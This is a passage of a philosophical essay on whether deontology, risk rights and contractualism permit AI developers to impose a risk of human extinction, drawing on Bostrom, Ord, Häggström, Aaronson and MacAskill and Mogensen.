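Suppose a government could pay for a system to deflect asteroids but spends the money on roads instead. If an asteroid then kills everyone, the government has failed to stop a sequence that it didn't start. According to the doctrine, this is easier to justify than launching an AI system that is equally likely to kill everyone.

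Even if letting extinction happen is easier to justify than causing it, it can still be wrong. Bob is permitted to drive past Victor because he would die if he stopped, but Woollard thinks you would have to drive a stranger with a heart attack to hospital even if this seriously damaged your car. Asteroid defence would cost each taxpayer far less than a car. If the danger were serious, refusing to pay for the defence could be a grave wrong.

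The government in the earlier example, which cancelled its deflection programme, is harder to classify. If the programme belongs to the government, cancelling it resembles the phone call to the accountant and counts as allowing harm. But one could also say it belongs to the people it protects, who paid for it through their taxes. Cancelling it would then be like driving Victor's own car out of the boulder's path, which Woollard counts as doing harm. A saboteur who cuts the wires does harm whoever owns the programme.

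### Putting a weight on killing

If killing is harder to justify than letting die, one can ask how much harder. Suppose that launching an AI system creates a probability q that it kills everyone and removes a probability p of extinction from other causes. On the cause-neutral view, the trade is acceptable if q is less than p. If harm done counts k times as much as an equal harm allowed, and L is the loss in either case, the condition becomes

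k × q × L < p × L, or q < p / k.

The risk the developer imposes must be less than 1/k of the risk it removes. A developer that removes ten percentage points of other extinction risk must impose less than one point if k is 10, and less than a tenth of a point if k is 100.

MacAskill and Mogensen use a similar method, taken from Seth Lazar. They rank outcomes by the strength of the agent's moral reasons, including reasons not to kill, and weight each outcome by its probability.

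Ord's estimates imply a risk of about 6.7% of existential catastrophe this century from all causes other than AI. Even if a safe launch removed all of this risk, the trade would be acceptable only if the AI risk were at most 0.67% for a k of 10, or 0.067% for a k of 100. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, which would be too high even if k were 1, meaning that killing is no worse than letting die.

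The superforecasters' median estimates were 0.38% for extinction from AI and about 0.6% for extinction from everything else. If AI removed all the other risks, a cause-neutral consequentialist could accept the risk from AI in exchange, but anyone who sets k above about 1.6 would have to refuse. The doctrine changes the verdict only when the risk AI removes is larger than the risk it adds, but less than k times as large.

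If everyday deaths also count, the doctrine permits much larger risks. In Bostrom's comparison between launching now and never launching, a failed launch costs the average person 40 years of life, and a successful one adds 1,360 to the 40 they already had. If years lost to the AI system count k times, launching is better when the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,360 > k × x × 40.

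The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 77% if k is 10, and to 25% if k is 100. So someone who thinks killing is a hundred times harder to justify than letting die could still accept a one-in-four chance of killing everyone. Like Bostrom's 97%, this figure does not account for the option of waiting. A deontologist may also deny that extra centuries for the living can make up for killing people, whatever the ratio.

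Since p can't be more than 100%, the simple formula never allows q to be more than 1/k. Suppose an asteroid is certain to kill everyone next month, and an AI system could deflect it but has a 15% chance of killing everyone first. If k is 10, the limit is 10%, so the formula oddly rules out using the system even though everyone will die without it.

Kamm's account of the doctrine suggests a way to avoid this problem. She thinks letting someone die is easier to justify than killing him, partly because he loses only life he would have had with the agent's help. Some killings share the features that make letting die easier to justify, and she regards these as no worse than letting die. Everyone would die next month without the AI system, so anyone it kills loses almost no life that they would have had otherwise.

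One could therefore apply k only to the deaths of people who would otherwise have survived. If the two dangers are independent, the condition is then

k × q × (1 − p) < p × (1 − q).

With a k of 10 and a 50% chance of an asteroid impact, the highest acceptable AI risk rises from 5% to about 9%. If the impact is certain, any AI risk below 100% is acceptable. When p is only a few per cent, as in most estimates of background extinction risk, the change makes little difference.

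### Absolute limits and thresholds

Deontologists who think nothing can override a constraint would refuse to use any k. A fixed weight suits the moderate view D'Alessandro describes in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. On this view, reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons to benefit, but not infinitely stronger, so killing one person to save a million may be acceptable.

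A moderate view can also set a threshold. Larry Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), describes the view that nobody may kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but that consequentialist principles override this constraint once enough lives are at risk. With a fixed weight of k = 100, killing ten people requires saving more than a thousand, whereas on the threshold view no such ratio applies once the stakes are high enough.

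Extinction would surely pass any reasonable threshold. Even a 1% chance of it amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. If consequentialist principles apply above the threshold, a company would be permitted to impose a 1% risk of extinction to remove a 1.1% risk. The constraint would then not protect humanity, although it would still protect the person on Foot's path.

A threshold deontologist could answer that the threshold should rise with the harm imposed, so that endangering everyone needs a far stronger justification than killing one person. But no catastrophe on Earth is much larger than the death of everyone, so only a difference in probability could justify endangering everyone. She would then have to say how much more probable the averted extinction must be, and so choose a value for k.

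### Can any value of k be justified?

Critics say that any choice of threshold is arbitrary. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* describes terrorists who will kill a hostage unless you murder someone. In other versions of the case, they hold two hostages, or three, and so on up to 400 on a hijacked plane. A moderate deontologist thinks the murder is wrong if it saves one person and permissible if it saves 400. It must presumably become permissible somewhere in between, but nothing seems to explain why this should happen at, say, 27 hostages and not 26.

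Appealing to a wise person's good judgement doesn't help, because even a wise person needs some basis for judging. A driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart attack patient to hospital can weigh one risk to life against another. But if the wrongness of murder doesn't come from its consequences, as deontologists believe, there seems to be no common unit for comparing it with the deaths of the hostages. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) writes that Alexander similarly worries that thresholds are alien to deontology and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples.

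The defences of the doctrine don't establish a value for k. Woollard's argument, for example, is only a reason to think that k is greater than 1. She argues that the constraint must hold even in emergencies, since Victor's body isn't really his if Bob may kill him whenever Bob's own life is at stake.

Judgements about cases narrow the range a little. If it is wrong to drive over one person to save five, k is at least 5, and if it is acceptable to kill one person to save a million, k is at most a million. Experiments suggest lower values. The reluctant participants in Ritov and Baron's vaccine study would accept about 5 deaths from the vaccine to prevent 10 from the disease, which corresponds to a k of 2. But they were choosing for their own child, and a rule against killing strangers might well be stricter.

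A deontologist can reply that even a very wide range for k may settle a practical question. Removing all of Ord's 6.7% would justify an AI risk of at most 1.3% if k is 5, and at most about 1 in 15 million if k is a million. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is far above both. The exact value of k would matter to someone who put the risk from AI at 0.5%, and they would have no principled way to choose between a k of 10 and a k of 20.

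Consequentialists also use weights they can't derive from first principles, such as the value of a year of life compared with a year's consumption, or the badness of a violated right on Sen's view. They can answer that people's choices reveal the value of a year of life, whereas a deontologist who takes k from people's choices may be measuring a bias. But consequentialists also need moral judgement to decide which choices to trust, so the charge of arbitrariness applies to both sides.

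A high k has unwelcome implications outside debates about AI. D’Alessandro notes that having a child brings about both the pains and the pleasures of that child's life. If benefits justify harms only when they are dramatically greater, then having children is wrong unless the good in a typical life vastly outweighs the bad, and perhaps humanity should allow itself to die out. The principle that forbids companies to risk human extinction would then also forbid people to prevent it by having children. A deontologist can avoid this conclusion by saying that the asymmetry doesn't apply to pains that are part of a life worth living.

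## Can a rule against killing apply to a small chance of killing?

A company that launches a dangerous AI system may well kill nobody. Decker argues that deontologists therefore can't easily oppose AI development "without hypocrisy". People who drive to work may run somebody over, and people who stop to chat may pass on the flu. Few deontologists give up driving or conversation, so they can't think that it is always wrong to raise other people's risk of death. They could reply that AI is far more dangerous than driving, but Decker thinks that once they argue about numbers they have accepted consequentialism.

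Decker is right that a rule against killing can't forbid every act that might kill. You may drive a friend to the airport even though you might hit a pedestrian, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* similarly rejects an unqualified right not to be put at risk, because people in modern societies constantly put one another in some danger.

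Limiting the rule to certain death wouldn't help, because hardly any act is certain to kill. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories that give some moral reasons infinitely more weight than others are in danger of becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when applied to risky acts.

Häggström compares a large risk with a minute one. In his example, a taxi driver offers to jump the gap in a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing you and your family, so of course you would refuse. If the driver instead proposed a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, Häggström wouldn't object, because crossing a street is far more dangerous.

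Häggström would be just as relaxed about an AI model with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. A one in a million chance of killing everyone is a harder case, since it amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström takes that figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

The difference in scale is enough to answer the charge of hypocrisy. According to figures that MacAskill and Mogensen cite, the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. That gives each motorist roughly a 1% lifetime chance of being in a fatal crash. If an AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, launching it causes about as many expected deaths as eight billion lifetimes of driving.

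A deontologist can argue about numbers without becoming a consequentialist, because she can estimate probabilities as carefully as anyone else and still give extra weight to the deaths she causes. But she needs a rule that permits driving but forbids some other risks of killing.

### A maximum acceptable risk

The simplest rule is a threshold. An act might be permissible only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below, say, 0.1%. An exact limit is as hard to justify as an exact value for k, and a single limit also ignores how many people would die. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine that you are about to press a button for some modest benefit, and the probability that it will kill one person is just below the limit. If you then learned that it would kill a million people with the same probability, surely you should reconsider.

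A limit meant only for extinction avoids the second problem. Aaronson defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of extinction they would accept from AI development, and his own is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive after 35 releases at 2% each. To keep the total at 2%, each of the 35 could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

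A limit on total risk would have to be shared among rival companies. The first to launch could use up the whole allowance, forcing a later company with a safer model to stop. Each company would also have an incentive to describe its release as the start of a new series.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found the same problem in a case with only two risks. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You may shoot a murderer, but not an innocent skier who has no idea what he is about to do. Suppose the highest permissible risk of shooting an innocent person is 5%, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then permissible on its own, but shooting both skiers is not, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%. If you avoid this result by judging each shot separately, you may kill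 both skiers with two bullets but not with a single bullet that hits both, which is absurd.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch propose limiting the risk to each person instead of the total risk of wronging somebody. Under that limit, you may shoot both skiers, whether with one bullet or two. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the same problem arises when one person faces several risks. Successive AI releases raise this problem because they all endanger the same eight billion people.

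### Weighting reasons by probability

The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks deontologists should do without thresholds. His *In dubious battle* considers a standard for killing modelled on the criminal law's "beyond a reasonable doubt" and rejects it in favour of decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

One of Lazar's objections concerns how people divide up the possibilities. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* gives the example of a firefighter who plans a controlled burn and may ignore any possibility with a probability below 1%. If a dangerous change in the weather is more likely than that, the firefighter can divide it by wind speed, direction and temperature until each possibility falls below 1%, and then ignore them all. Decker mentions plagues, nuclear weapons and armies of drones as ways AI might kill everyone. An AI company could similarly divide a 5% risk of extinction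 into ten such scenarios of 0.5% each and ignore them all.

In Lazar's own method, which MacAskill and Mogensen borrow, you weight your reasons for and against an act by the probability that they apply. The reasons can be agent-relative, so a death you cause can still count k times as much as one you allow.

Suppose that k is 10 and that an AI system would end everyday deaths if it worked. A one in a million chance of it killing everyone then weighs as much as 80,000 deaths from other causes, about as many as occur in half a day. A 1% chance weighs as much as 800 million, or nearly 13 years of such deaths. Häggström's 1 in 10³⁰ chance weighs practically nothing. Because the method has no cut-off, a company gains nothing by dividing a risk into scenarios or spreading it over many releases.

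Even someone who thinks that nothing can justify killing an innocent person can use a version of this method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which saving lives adds at most 100 points, however many lives are saved, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. You may then never kill an innocent person for certain, however many people that would save, but you may take up to a 10% chance of killing one to save enough others. If each further killing also subtracts 1,000 points, the highest acceptable chance of killing everyone is about 1 in 80 billion. That limit would rule out launching any AI system whose makers were even slightly worried that it would cause extinction.

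Some deontologists doubt that any such calculation can capture what is wrong with recklessness. In the outcomes where a reckless act harms nobody, the standard method treats it like a safe act. But someone who risks your life may wrong you even if you are not harmed. Lazar can add that wrong to the reasons against the act. He already thinks a soldier who kills an innocent person does something worse if she knew her victim was likely to be innocent, because taking the larger risk shows more disrespect.

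Lazar also acknowledges that deontologists need a theory of how to judge a series of choices. He thinks that whether to judge an act alone or as part of a series can depend on whether the act is necessary to the series and the series as a whole is justified. On this approach, a company that defended a risky model as a necessary step towards a safe one would have to defend the combined risk of all the steps.

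### A right against risk

Other philosophers focus on the person in danger. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith (2024) discusses the widely held view that people have a right not to have others put them at risk. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep, and the gun doesn't fire. You suffer no harm or fear, but most people would say the player violated your rights.

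However, a neighbour who makes toast also puts you at risk, because the toaster could start a fire that kills you, though the chance is perhaps one in billions. Smith gives a counterexample to the obvious response that the right covers only larger risks. The player picks one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet, and fires it at you. If each revolver has six chambers, your risk of death is 1 in 600,000, and adding more revolvers could make it smaller than the risk from the toaster. The game still seems wrong however much the player enjoys it, and a bystander would be justified in using force to stop it.

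This case is awkward for Lazar too. He mentions that people drive to the shops for chocolate at a small risk to others. If getting chocolate can justify that risk, it's unclear why enough enjoyment couldn't justify a game of roulette that is safer than the drive. Lazar could reply that this kind of enjoyment doesn't count, or that the game is disrespectful.

A right that covers only large risks also has strange implications when danger is spread across many people. In an example from David McCarthy, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure to a harmful amount. Or he can dump it in a river, where each of a million people would have a 1 in a million chance. If the right applies only above a level of risk between these figures, he violates it by using the pond but not by using the river, even though dumping the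 chemical in the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody. Companies that endanger everyone in the world could similarly point out that each individual's risk is small.

McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that some risks require the other person's consent and others don't. According to Smith, McCarthy thinks that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. On this view, the river is much worse than the pond because it involves a million infringements instead of one. But your neighbour also infringes your rights whenever he makes toast, because doing so imposes a small risk on you, and his only justification is that he enjoys toast. Critics object that rights would be worth very little if so small a pleasure could outweigh them.

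McCarthy distinguishes making toast from playing roulette by intention, because the roulette player means to create a risk. Smith replies with a case in which a man whose toaster is broken agrees to play low-risk roulette on a sleeping neighbour in exchange for toast. He wants only the toast, but he is hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill. Likewise, an AI developer can't rely solely on not wanting to endanger anyone.

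Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher who works on risk, thinks it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk only if the exposure belongs to "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". This explains why driving is permissible, at least where the roads are reasonably safe. Unlike the roulette player, drivers belong to such a system, because they endanger one another and even people who never drive get deliveries and ambulances.

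This rule helps most with Decker's comparison, because it distinguishes driving from AI by more than the size of the risk. A few companies impose the risk from AI, and most of the people they endanger impose nothing similar in return. The companies can still argue that everyone stands to benefit, which is a separate dispute. Showing that such risks had become customary wouldn't be enough. Smith mentions Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", in which a village stones one of its members to death every year, and doubts that a long tradition would do much to excuse a game of roulette.

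Smith's own solution is to distinguish two kinds of risk, one based on how probable a harm is and the other on how normal it would be. A toaster that burns down a house has malfunctioned, whereas a loaded revolver that fires has worked properly. Developers might compare a lethal AI system to the faulty toaster, but the revolver may be the better comparison if ordinary training methods tend to produce systems with goals that nobody chose.

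### The Paralysis Argument

MacAskill and Mogensen think everyday risks cause much deeper trouble for deontologists. They ask you to imagine the Dice of Fortuna, a pair of enchanted dice sealed in a box. You don't know how many sides they have or which numbers are on them. If you shake the box, you get a dollar. If the total is then below average, someone's life will be saved, and if it isn't, someone will be killed.

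A consequentialist might as well take the dollar, if the two results are equally likely. A deontologist should refuse. If killing someone counts k times as much as saving someone, the value of a roll, measured in lives saved and ignoring the dollar, is

½ × 1 − ½ × k = (1 − k) / 2,

which is negative whenever k is more than 1. When k is 10, a roll is worth −4.5.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that people roll dice like these whenever they leave the house. Suppose you drive to the supermarket and briefly delay other cars. Some of the other drivers will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so your trip will probably cause a different child to be born. Everything that child does, including any effect on who is born next, is then partly a result of your trip. Over the centuries, some of these people will cause fatal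 crashes that would not have happened otherwise, and others will prevent some.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing harm, and also stronger than reasons to benefit people.
2. Reasons to benefit people yourself are not much stronger, if at all, than reasons to let them benefit in other ways.
3. Almost everything you do causes and prevents many harms that you can't foresee.
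4. You have no more reason to expect benefits than harms among these effects.
5. The unforeseeable effects matter far more than the foreseeable ones.
6. So you should do as little as possible.

Suppose that the trip for milk eventually causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others. If k is 10, the deaths you cause count as 10,000, so the balance is −9,000, which the benefit of having milk can't outweigh. If you sit still at home, people will also die in the future, but you will only have allowed their deaths. The argument also applies to saving a drowning child, because the rest of the child's life and all her descendants are then effects of your act.

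MacAskill and Mogensen note that some devout Jains end their lives by sitting motionless until they starve, to avoid harming any living thing. They think it would be absurd to conclude that we should do the same, and that deontologists must therefore give up or revise some part of their view.

### Objections that MacAskill and Mogensen answer

The philosopher James Lenman holds that we ordinarily shouldn't be concerned with effects nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that there is no good way to define "foreseeable". It can't mean "certain", since that would excuse recklessness. If it means "probable enough", we have to say how probable, and their button case is a reason to reject any single threshold.

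They also reject the idea that you do no harm when the chain of events is very complicated or passes through other people's choices. They rely on the cases of the magician's box and the dictator who wants to buy weapons.

A more technical objection assumes that you harm a person only if she would otherwise have been better off. On this account, you can't harm anyone who owes their existence to your trip, and eventually that will include everyone. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that many deontologists reject this account. Even if it is correct, they expect it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owed their existence to the trip. Until then, people who exist because of the trip could harm many others who would have existed anyway.

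Sitting still can also kill someone. If an earthquake throws you on top of a woman and you stay there until she suffocates, you have killed her, not merely let her die. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they don't know exactly what makes this case special, so they aren't certain that their argument requires people to sit still. But they suspect that any alternative, such as following every impulse and never planning anything, would be almost as bad.

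The reply they favour is to devote your life to improving the distant future, for example by trying to prevent pandemics that could cause human extinction. Your acts then have an expected long-term benefit that could outweigh the harms. This is extremely demanding, and it brings deontologists close to consequentialists in practice. It may not work, since a longer future will contain more harms as well as more benefits, and deontologists give extra weight to the harms they cause. Those who want to launch AI and those who want to stop it could also both claim this exemption, because both often say that they are protecting humanity's future.

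### Unruh and Chappell

Charlotte Unruh's *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) defends a smaller revision, on which doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when the act, judged in advance, doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm. Your trip to the supermarket may lead to a death in 2200, but as far as anyone can tell, it doesn't raise anyone's chance of dying then. The extra weight on doing harm therefore doesn't apply to those distant effects, and you may make the trip.

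This seems right about milk. But the Dice of Fortuna may not raise anyone's overall risk either, if each person is as likely to be saved as killed, and Unruh's principle would then give no special reason to refuse the dollar. The same goes for the device that swaps a risk of the asteroid world for an equal risk of the AI world, so a deontologist who adopts the principle would apparently have to accept exchange in this case. MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar defence, which appeals to everyone's expected benefit, because they think constraints on harming can apply even when nobody's prospects get worse.

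Richard Yetter Chappell, in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), discusses a reply suggested by the philosopher David O'Brien. Shoppers don't intend any distant deaths or use them as a means. If constraints cover only intended harms, as in the doctrine of double effect, shopping breaks none of them. Chappell thinks this may avoid paralysis, but that most deontologists also want to forbid driving over one person on the way to save five, although the driver doesn't intend that death. Howard Nye, who published a similar argument in 2014, objects to the double-effect reply by comparing small harms that people use as a means with much larger side effects. Deontologists who oppose AI have a further reason to avoid the reply, since a rule against only intended harm would excuse AI developers as well as shoppers.

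Chappell suspects that people object to harming someone mainly when the victim is vivid to them. They can picture the person on the narrow path, but not someone who will die in a car crash in 200 years. If vividness is the only difference between the two cases, it is a poor reason to give one death more weight than the other, and constraints against harming the person on the path become harder to justify too. A deontologist can answer that the cases also differ in what the driver knows. She can see that driving on will kill the person on the path, but she has no evidence that buying milk will kill anyone in particular.

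### Foreseeable harm from AI

The same difference in evidence separates AI from the trip to the supermarket. The Paralysis Argument depends on our having no more reason to expect a given harm from acting than from staying at home. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Picking up a pen with your left hand instead of your right might cause typhoons centuries from now, but it is just as likely to prevent them. Greaves thinks you may treat the two possibilities as equally probable and ignore them.

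AI developers aren't in this position. They can describe how their systems might kill everyone, and some of them estimate the probability. There is also evidence that AI could prevent deaths, and it is hard to weigh that against the danger. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. It makes the decision difficult but doesn't justify ignoring the danger.

Premise 5 also fails for the outcome in which everyone dies. The distant effects of saving a child may matter more than the rescue itself because they can reach people born centuries later. After extinction there would be no people left to harm or benefit, so no later effects on humanity could outweigh the deaths.

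The Paralysis Argument applies to AI developers as it does to everyone. Their work changes who is born, but so does a protest against it or a law that stops it. If the argument is sound, it counts against all of these and gives no reason to prefer a launch to a ban. A defender of AI can make better use of it as an attack on deontology, since someone who abandons premise 1 to escape paralysis can no longer say that killing needs a stronger justification than letting die.

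Deontologists don't have to go that far. Unruh's principle gives the extra weight only to acts that raise someone's risk, and a launch would raise it unless it removed at least as much danger as it created. On Ord's estimates, it would remove less than it created. The answer could change if everyday deaths count as well, because people now alive will almost certainly die without technology of this kind. A company could then argue that even a dangerous launch lowers each person's overall risk of an early death, in which case Unruh's principle would give no special reason to forbid it.

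## Would consent or a shared benefit make the risk acceptable?

Bostrom compares a company that could show that launching its AI system lowers everyone's overall risk of an early death to a surgeon. He thinks building superintelligence is more like a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, the analogy critics have used. Without the operation, the patient will probably die within months. The operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many years of better health.

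When someone fires a revolver at a sleeping neighbour, the neighbour, unlike the surgeon's patient, has nothing to gain and hasn't agreed to the danger. Either can be true without the other. Two friends who take turns with the revolver have agreed to a danger that benefits neither of them. A surgeon who ties down an unwilling patient and performs the bypass may improve his prospects, but most people would condemn her even if the operation succeeded. So a benefit to the person in danger doesn't make a risk acceptable if he is able to refuse the risk and does.

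Even if Bostrom is right about the benefits, AI development looks more like an operation on people who haven't been asked for their consent. A heart surgeon can quote the death rate from thousands of earlier operations, but Häggström points out that nobody has reliable estimates of the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. A surgeon can also operate only on the patients who want it, whereas a company that risks everyone's life can't exempt the people who object.

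### Who stands to gain?

A risk is easier to justify to people if it improves their own prospects. Rüger (2018) states a principle of this kind in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. Under this "ex ante Pareto principle", we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than any alternative. "Ex ante" means that we judge people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out.

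Whether AI passes this test depends on the alternative. Compared with never launching, a launch does well if it would let people live for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's calculations. Even a 20-year-old with 60 years left would then gain years of life on average at any risk below about 96%. If AI added only ten years to each life, the 20-year-old should accept at most a 14% risk, while an 80-year-old with eight years left could accept up to 56%.

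The more realistic alternative is to wait. Suppose the risk is 10% if the company launches now and 2% if it launches in ten years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has a 90% chance of surviving an immediate launch, and about a 97% chance of living through both the wait and the later launch. For an 85-year-old with a one in four chance of living another ten years, the figures are 90% and about 25%. Waiting is better for the 20-year-old and much worse for the 85-year-old, so neither date is best for everyone. Illness and poverty divide people in the same way. A 20-year-old with an incurable cancer has as much reason to hurry as the 85-year-old, and people whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain.

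The principle doesn't resolve conflicts of interest like this one. Giving priority to the worst off might, but people disagree about who the worst off are. Bostrom considers the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, while living much longer adds little. On that view, the young have the stronger claim, and they should prefer to wait. Bostrom rejects this view. He argues that extra years may seem worth little today mainly because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which AI might relieve.

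### Judging a risk before or after the event

Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds roughly that an act is wrong if no one could reasonably reject the principles that forbid it. People may object only on their own behalf, and small complaints don't add up to a large one. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Killing him is wrong on this view because his complaint is stronger than any one of theirs.

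Contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint when nobody knows who will be harmed. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view, which measures a complaint by each person's prospects beforehand. Rüger discusses one of Frick's cases, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die.

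Frick would choose the second vaccine. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine gives each child an expected value of 8 and the second gives 9.99. Whatever happens, we can tell every child, "we did what was in your own best interest". This argument is much like Bostrom's case for the operation, applied to one patient at a time.

Ex post contractualists compare the complaints of those who actually lose. With the second vaccine, some child is practically certain to die, and that child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg. Ex post contractualists would therefore choose the first vaccine.

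Rüger defends a version of the ex post view with a case about 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must choose whether a villain shoots the one hostage whose box isn't bulletproof or shoots at the other 25, whom flying glass will disfigure, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view you should let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should make that death acceptable.

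The ex post view may be more lenient about extinction than about smaller disasters. If an AI system gave each of eight billion people an independent 1% chance of death, about 80 million would certainly die, and their complaints would count in full. If it had a 1% chance of killing everyone together, probably nobody would die. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable only when at least one person is almost certain to suffer it, and allows that ex post contractualists may otherwise discount complaints by the probability of harm. Each person's complaint about the extinction risk would then be 1% as strong as a complaint about certain death. It is hard to believe that a risk is so much easier to justify because everyone would live or die together.

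A different problem with the ex ante view is that one person's interest could justify endangering everybody. Suppose a company can launch its AI system now, with a probability x of killing everyone, or wait until the system is practically safe. One patient will die if the company waits but could be cured if it launches now. Waiting takes away her 1 − x chance of a long life, while launching gives each healthy young person a chance x of losing theirs. If only the strongest complaint counts, the company should launch at any risk below 50%. If a complaint about being killed counts ten times as much as one about not being saved, the limit falls to about 9%, which is still a very high risk to impose on eight billion people for one patient.

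Contractualists often add that victims should get compensation. In a case Endörfer discusses, debris from a plane tears off the arm of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. Ten million people live under the flight paths, and each has a one in a million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten will be hurt. Rahul Kumar thinks that air travel is permissible if airlines take due care and people like Jeb can claim compensation. Endörfer agrees that Jeb should be compensated but argues that the ex ante view can justify paying him only for the tiny risk, not for the loss of his arm.

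Nobody could pay or receive compensation after extinction, so a company would have to compensate people in advance. At Jones's figure of about $100,000 per American for a 1% risk of death, payments in the United States alone would exceed the country's yearly GDP.

### Which objections to extinction count?

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) lists four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because people who never exist have no complaint and the value of civilisation isn't in itself a reason any individual can raise on her own behalf.

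The two objections that Finneron-Burns accepts apply equally to the deaths in the asteroid world and the AI world. But contractualism is a theory of what people may do to one another. In a passage that barnoldlaw (2023) quotes in *Extinction*, she explains that we wrong people when we can't justify our actions to them with acceptable reasons. If nobody could have stopped the asteroid, nobody did anything that needs justifying to the victims. If a government could have stopped it and didn't, the victims can object to a principle that let the government stand by. In the AI world, they can object to a principle that let the company gamble with their lives.

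The theory doesn't condemn human-caused extinction as such, however. If humanity faded away painlessly by everyone's free choice, perhaps nobody would have a complaint.

Dropping the first objection also removes the main argument for a very long delay, which depended on counting future generations. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that contractualists needn't drop the objection. They borrow Derek Parfit's idea that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it isn't better for her than never existing. Possible people might then have a claim to exist, though a different kind from the claims of people already alive. If so, caution could be justified to future people too, but contractualists would have to say how strong a possible person's claim is compared with that of a patient dying now.

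### Can eight billion people consent?

Häggström's taxi driver, who wants to jump the gap in a lifting bridge, at least asks his passengers first and stops if they refuse. Häggström considers whether AI companies should have to obtain everyone's informed consent, as doctors do with their patients. He finds that this requirement works poorly for projects that affect the whole world, because a single person could veto any of them. Häggström thinks this would stop the technological progress that has created so much wealth.

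A weaker standard would require only most people to agree. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks majority agreement shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström reports this view and accepts the dilemma that giving everyone a veto would block almost every large project, while refusing it would expose some people to a danger they never agreed to.

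Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent from the whole population. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He adds that a successful launch would still transform work and society, so the companies would need this consent even if nobody expected a catastrophe.

Collective consent of this kind differs from a patient's consent to an operation. The patient gives up her own complaint if the operation goes wrong, but a voter who loses an election hasn't given up hers. An election can still be a fair way to decide when people disagree and must all live with the same decision, which is a good reason to prefer a vote to a company's private judgement. But Americans make up only about 4% of the people whom an American company would endanger, so even a unanimous vote in the United States would leave out nearly everyone at risk.

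### One person's 2%

The "Faust parameter" of 2% that Häggström discusses was originally narrower than a limit on the risk from AI in general. Aaronson, in *Should GPT exist?*, defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Some readers took this for a forecast, and Aaronson had to explain in his next post that he had only said what he would tolerate. (His actual forecast, which also came to about 2%, was a separate figure.)

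Aaronson's number is the risk he would take for knowledge. Someone who doesn't much care how quantum gravity works has no reason to take the same gamble. A surgeon's willingness to have an operation herself doesn't entitle her to perform it on others. People are also poor judges of what others would accept. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance.

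Knowing everybody's Faust parameter wouldn't determine what risk is acceptable. If the lowest one sets the limit, anybody who accepts no risk has a veto. If the median sets it, up to half the population may face more danger than they would accept.

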